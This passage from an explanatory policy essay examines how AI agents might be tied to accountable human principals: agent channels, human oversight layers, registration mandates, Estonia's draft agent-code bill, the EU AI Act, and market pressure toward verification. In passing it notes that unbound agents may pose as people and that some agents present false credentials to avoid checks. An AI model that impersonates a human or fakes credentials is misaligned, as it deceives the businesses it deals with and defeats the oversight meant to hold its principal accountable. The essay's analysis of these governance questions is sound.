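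A separate entrance for agents, which Chan and colleagues call an "agent channel", would make limits easier to enforce. It can be as simple as a different web address with its own rules. If a harmful program spreads from agent to agent, the service can close the channel while people keep ordering. Services could attract agents to the channel with simpler pages and higher speed limits. In 2025 Chan and colleagues thought there might not be much time to set up such channels, because agents would soon be able to use human websites. Muse and other agents now use those sites routinely. A channel with strict rules for unbound agents gives those agents another reason to pose as people.

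A person can review actions that could do serious damage before the agent takes them. Chan and colleagues describe an "oversight layer", which monitors an agent, picks out actions that need attention and lets somebody correct or reject them. They point out that both the agent's owner and the businesses dealing with it could use one. An employee of the wholesaler might approve large or unusual orders, for example. At two minutes per order, though, reviewing 1,000 orders takes about 33 hours, so the wholesaler has to charge for the review or restrict it to orders that are worth the time.

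For some purchases, none of this is enough. People have used fertiliser with a high ammonium nitrate content to make bombs, so EU law requires anyone selling it to check who the buyer is, which means an unbound agent can't buy it however large its deposit.

### The dispute over mandates

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to insist on identified agents without any law, since nobody likes to extend credit to a stranger. They give four reasons why this won't be enough:

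- Victims often don't choose whom they deal with. A pedestrian can't check the credentials of an AI-driven car before it hits them.
- Some agents will present false credentials.
- Sometimes both sides want secrecy, as when one sells illegal goods and the other buys them.
- Some businesses would rather not know. Checking costs money and drives away customers, and a business that never asked is harder to blame.

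They therefore want the law to place duties on both agents and the businesses that deal with them. An agent that takes economically significant actions would need a registered A-corp (their proposed AI-run company with human owners) and would have to show its credentials. Businesses would have to check those credentials, and one that didn't might share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to banks and payment services. The business wouldn't normally learn the owner's name, just as a shop that accepts a credit card relies on the bank to know who the customer is.

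A mandate helps most with the fourth problem, since a business that has to check can no longer profit from staying ignorant. It helps less with the other three. People who trade in illegal goods won't obey a registration law, and a false credential causes its owner no trouble until someone detects it. The pedestrian benefits only if investigators can trace the car to its registration afterwards.

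The duty to check also depends on a business knowing when it is dealing with an agent, but few agents identify themselves and some pass for people. Arbel and colleagues say that people who shop for themselves would face no new checks. But a wholesaler that could be liable for missing an agent would have a strong reason to ask every visitor for identification, including a florist who orders without an agent.

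Arbel and colleagues also outline a lighter version for high-risk fields, such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, and for settings like driving where agents inevitably affect strangers. This is closer to the view of Chan and colleagues, who want agents to be linkable to legal identities but would not necessarily require the link everywhere. The system in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* similarly lets each service decide whether to require proof that an agent is bound to a principal.

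A rough calculation supports limiting a mandate to larger transactions. Suppose binding cuts the expected loss from fraud from 1% of an order's value to 0.5%. At the florist's cost of 3 euros per order, binding pays for itself only on orders above 3 / 0.005 = 600 euros. For the supermarket chain, which pays 0.3 cents per order, the threshold is 60 cents. The fraud rates are invented, but any fixed cost per order creates a minimum order value below which binding loses money. A mandate that covered orders of every size would therefore suit the chain but put the florist at a disadvantage.

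Thresholds based on money don't work for every harm. An agent can spread a damaging rumour without spending any money, and a principal could avoid a 600-euro limit by splitting a 900-euro order into two of 450. A law would have to apply the limit to the principal's combined orders, which is difficult when the principal is unknown.

### Laws and bills so far

Estonia has gone furthest towards a register of agents and their principals. In June 2026 its prime minister announced plans to give agents official digital identities, which some newspapers reported as giving AI legal rights. Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, replied that the plan would only extend the country's existing system of delegated authority to agents, without making them legal persons.

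The draft law would let people register an "agent code" linked to their identity, so that the authorities could find out whom an agent was acting for. Delovye Vedomosti's *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах* (2026) reported that the government allowed 12 days for consultation, and that practitioners, public bodies and lawyers criticised the draft. Cybernetica, which helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections and called the draft contradictory and potentially dangerous, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). No ministry had endorsed the draft by the deadline.

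Cybernetica's main technical objection was that a number in a register doesn't make an agent secure. Arne Ansper, its development manager, said agents would also need authentication and signatures as strong as those of an Estonian ID card. Otherwise, people might give broad powers to an agent that was easier to attack than they were.

*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reported that the cabinet nevertheless approved the bill on 12 November. Parliament still has to vote on it. The original plan covered companies and allowed several agents per person, but Daily Baltic reported that only individuals would be able to register at first, with one agent each. A florist could register a personal assistant but not an agent for the shop. The one-agent limit would also prevent people from protecting their privacy by using separate agents for work and private life. Because registration is voluntary,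 the bill doesn't yet shut anyone out.

Other laws assign responsibility without a register. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue as a defense that it caused the harm autonomously, but the victim still has to find them. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would ban AI systems from owning property or managing companies, which would rule out A-corps there.

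The EU's AI Act requires companies to register many high-risk AI systems in a public database before selling them, and companies outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. A wholesaler could use the entry to identify the company behind a product, but not to find out which of the product's thousands of users had sent a particular agent. The Act also requires companies to design AI systems so that people know when they are dealing with one, and Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's identifier could help companies meet that duty.

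### How voluntary schemes become compulsory

Binding could become unavoidable even without these laws. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a flower market, 20 of them belong to fraudsters, and 90% of the honest principals get verified but none of the fraudsters do. That leaves 98 honest agents and 20 fraudulent ones without a verified principal, so the share of fraud among unbound agents rises from 2% to 17%. A wholesaler then has a good reason to refuse all unbound agents, although most are still honest. Each refusal gives the remaining honest principals another reason to get verified, and those who can't are left in a group with a growing share of fraudsters.

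Companies that sell identity systems are already pushing in this direction. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* reports that leading vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a basic requirement. Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to play a large part too, because customers prefer services where a real person is responsible and platforms lose money to fake accounts. They cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through many fake accounts.

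India's national identity number, Aadhaar, followed a similar path with more state involvement. It was voluntary when enrolment began in 2010. By 2017 the government was telling people to link it to their bank accounts and phone numbers, and anyone without an Aadhaar number had trouble living normally. The Supreme Court struck down both requirements in 2018 but allowed the government to keep requiring the number for tax returns and many welfare payments.

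A few large companies can make identification compulsory without a law, as happened with email. For years, senders could choose whether to use the technical standards that prove which domain a message came from. In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring them for mail to their users, and almost everyone who sends newsletters had to comply. But the strictest requirements applied only to bulk senders, which Google defined as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Large marketplaces could similarly ask agents for a verified principal only above a certain number or value of orders.

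A law can also require services to allow some anonymity. German law obliges online services to let people use and pay for them anonymously or under a pseudonym, where this is technically possible and reasonable. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied an earlier version of the rule to Facebook, in a case about older accounts. It decided Facebook had to let users appear under pseudonyms but could ask for their real names when they signed up. The florist could rely on a rule like that to hide their name from other customers, but somebody with no papers would still be unable to register.
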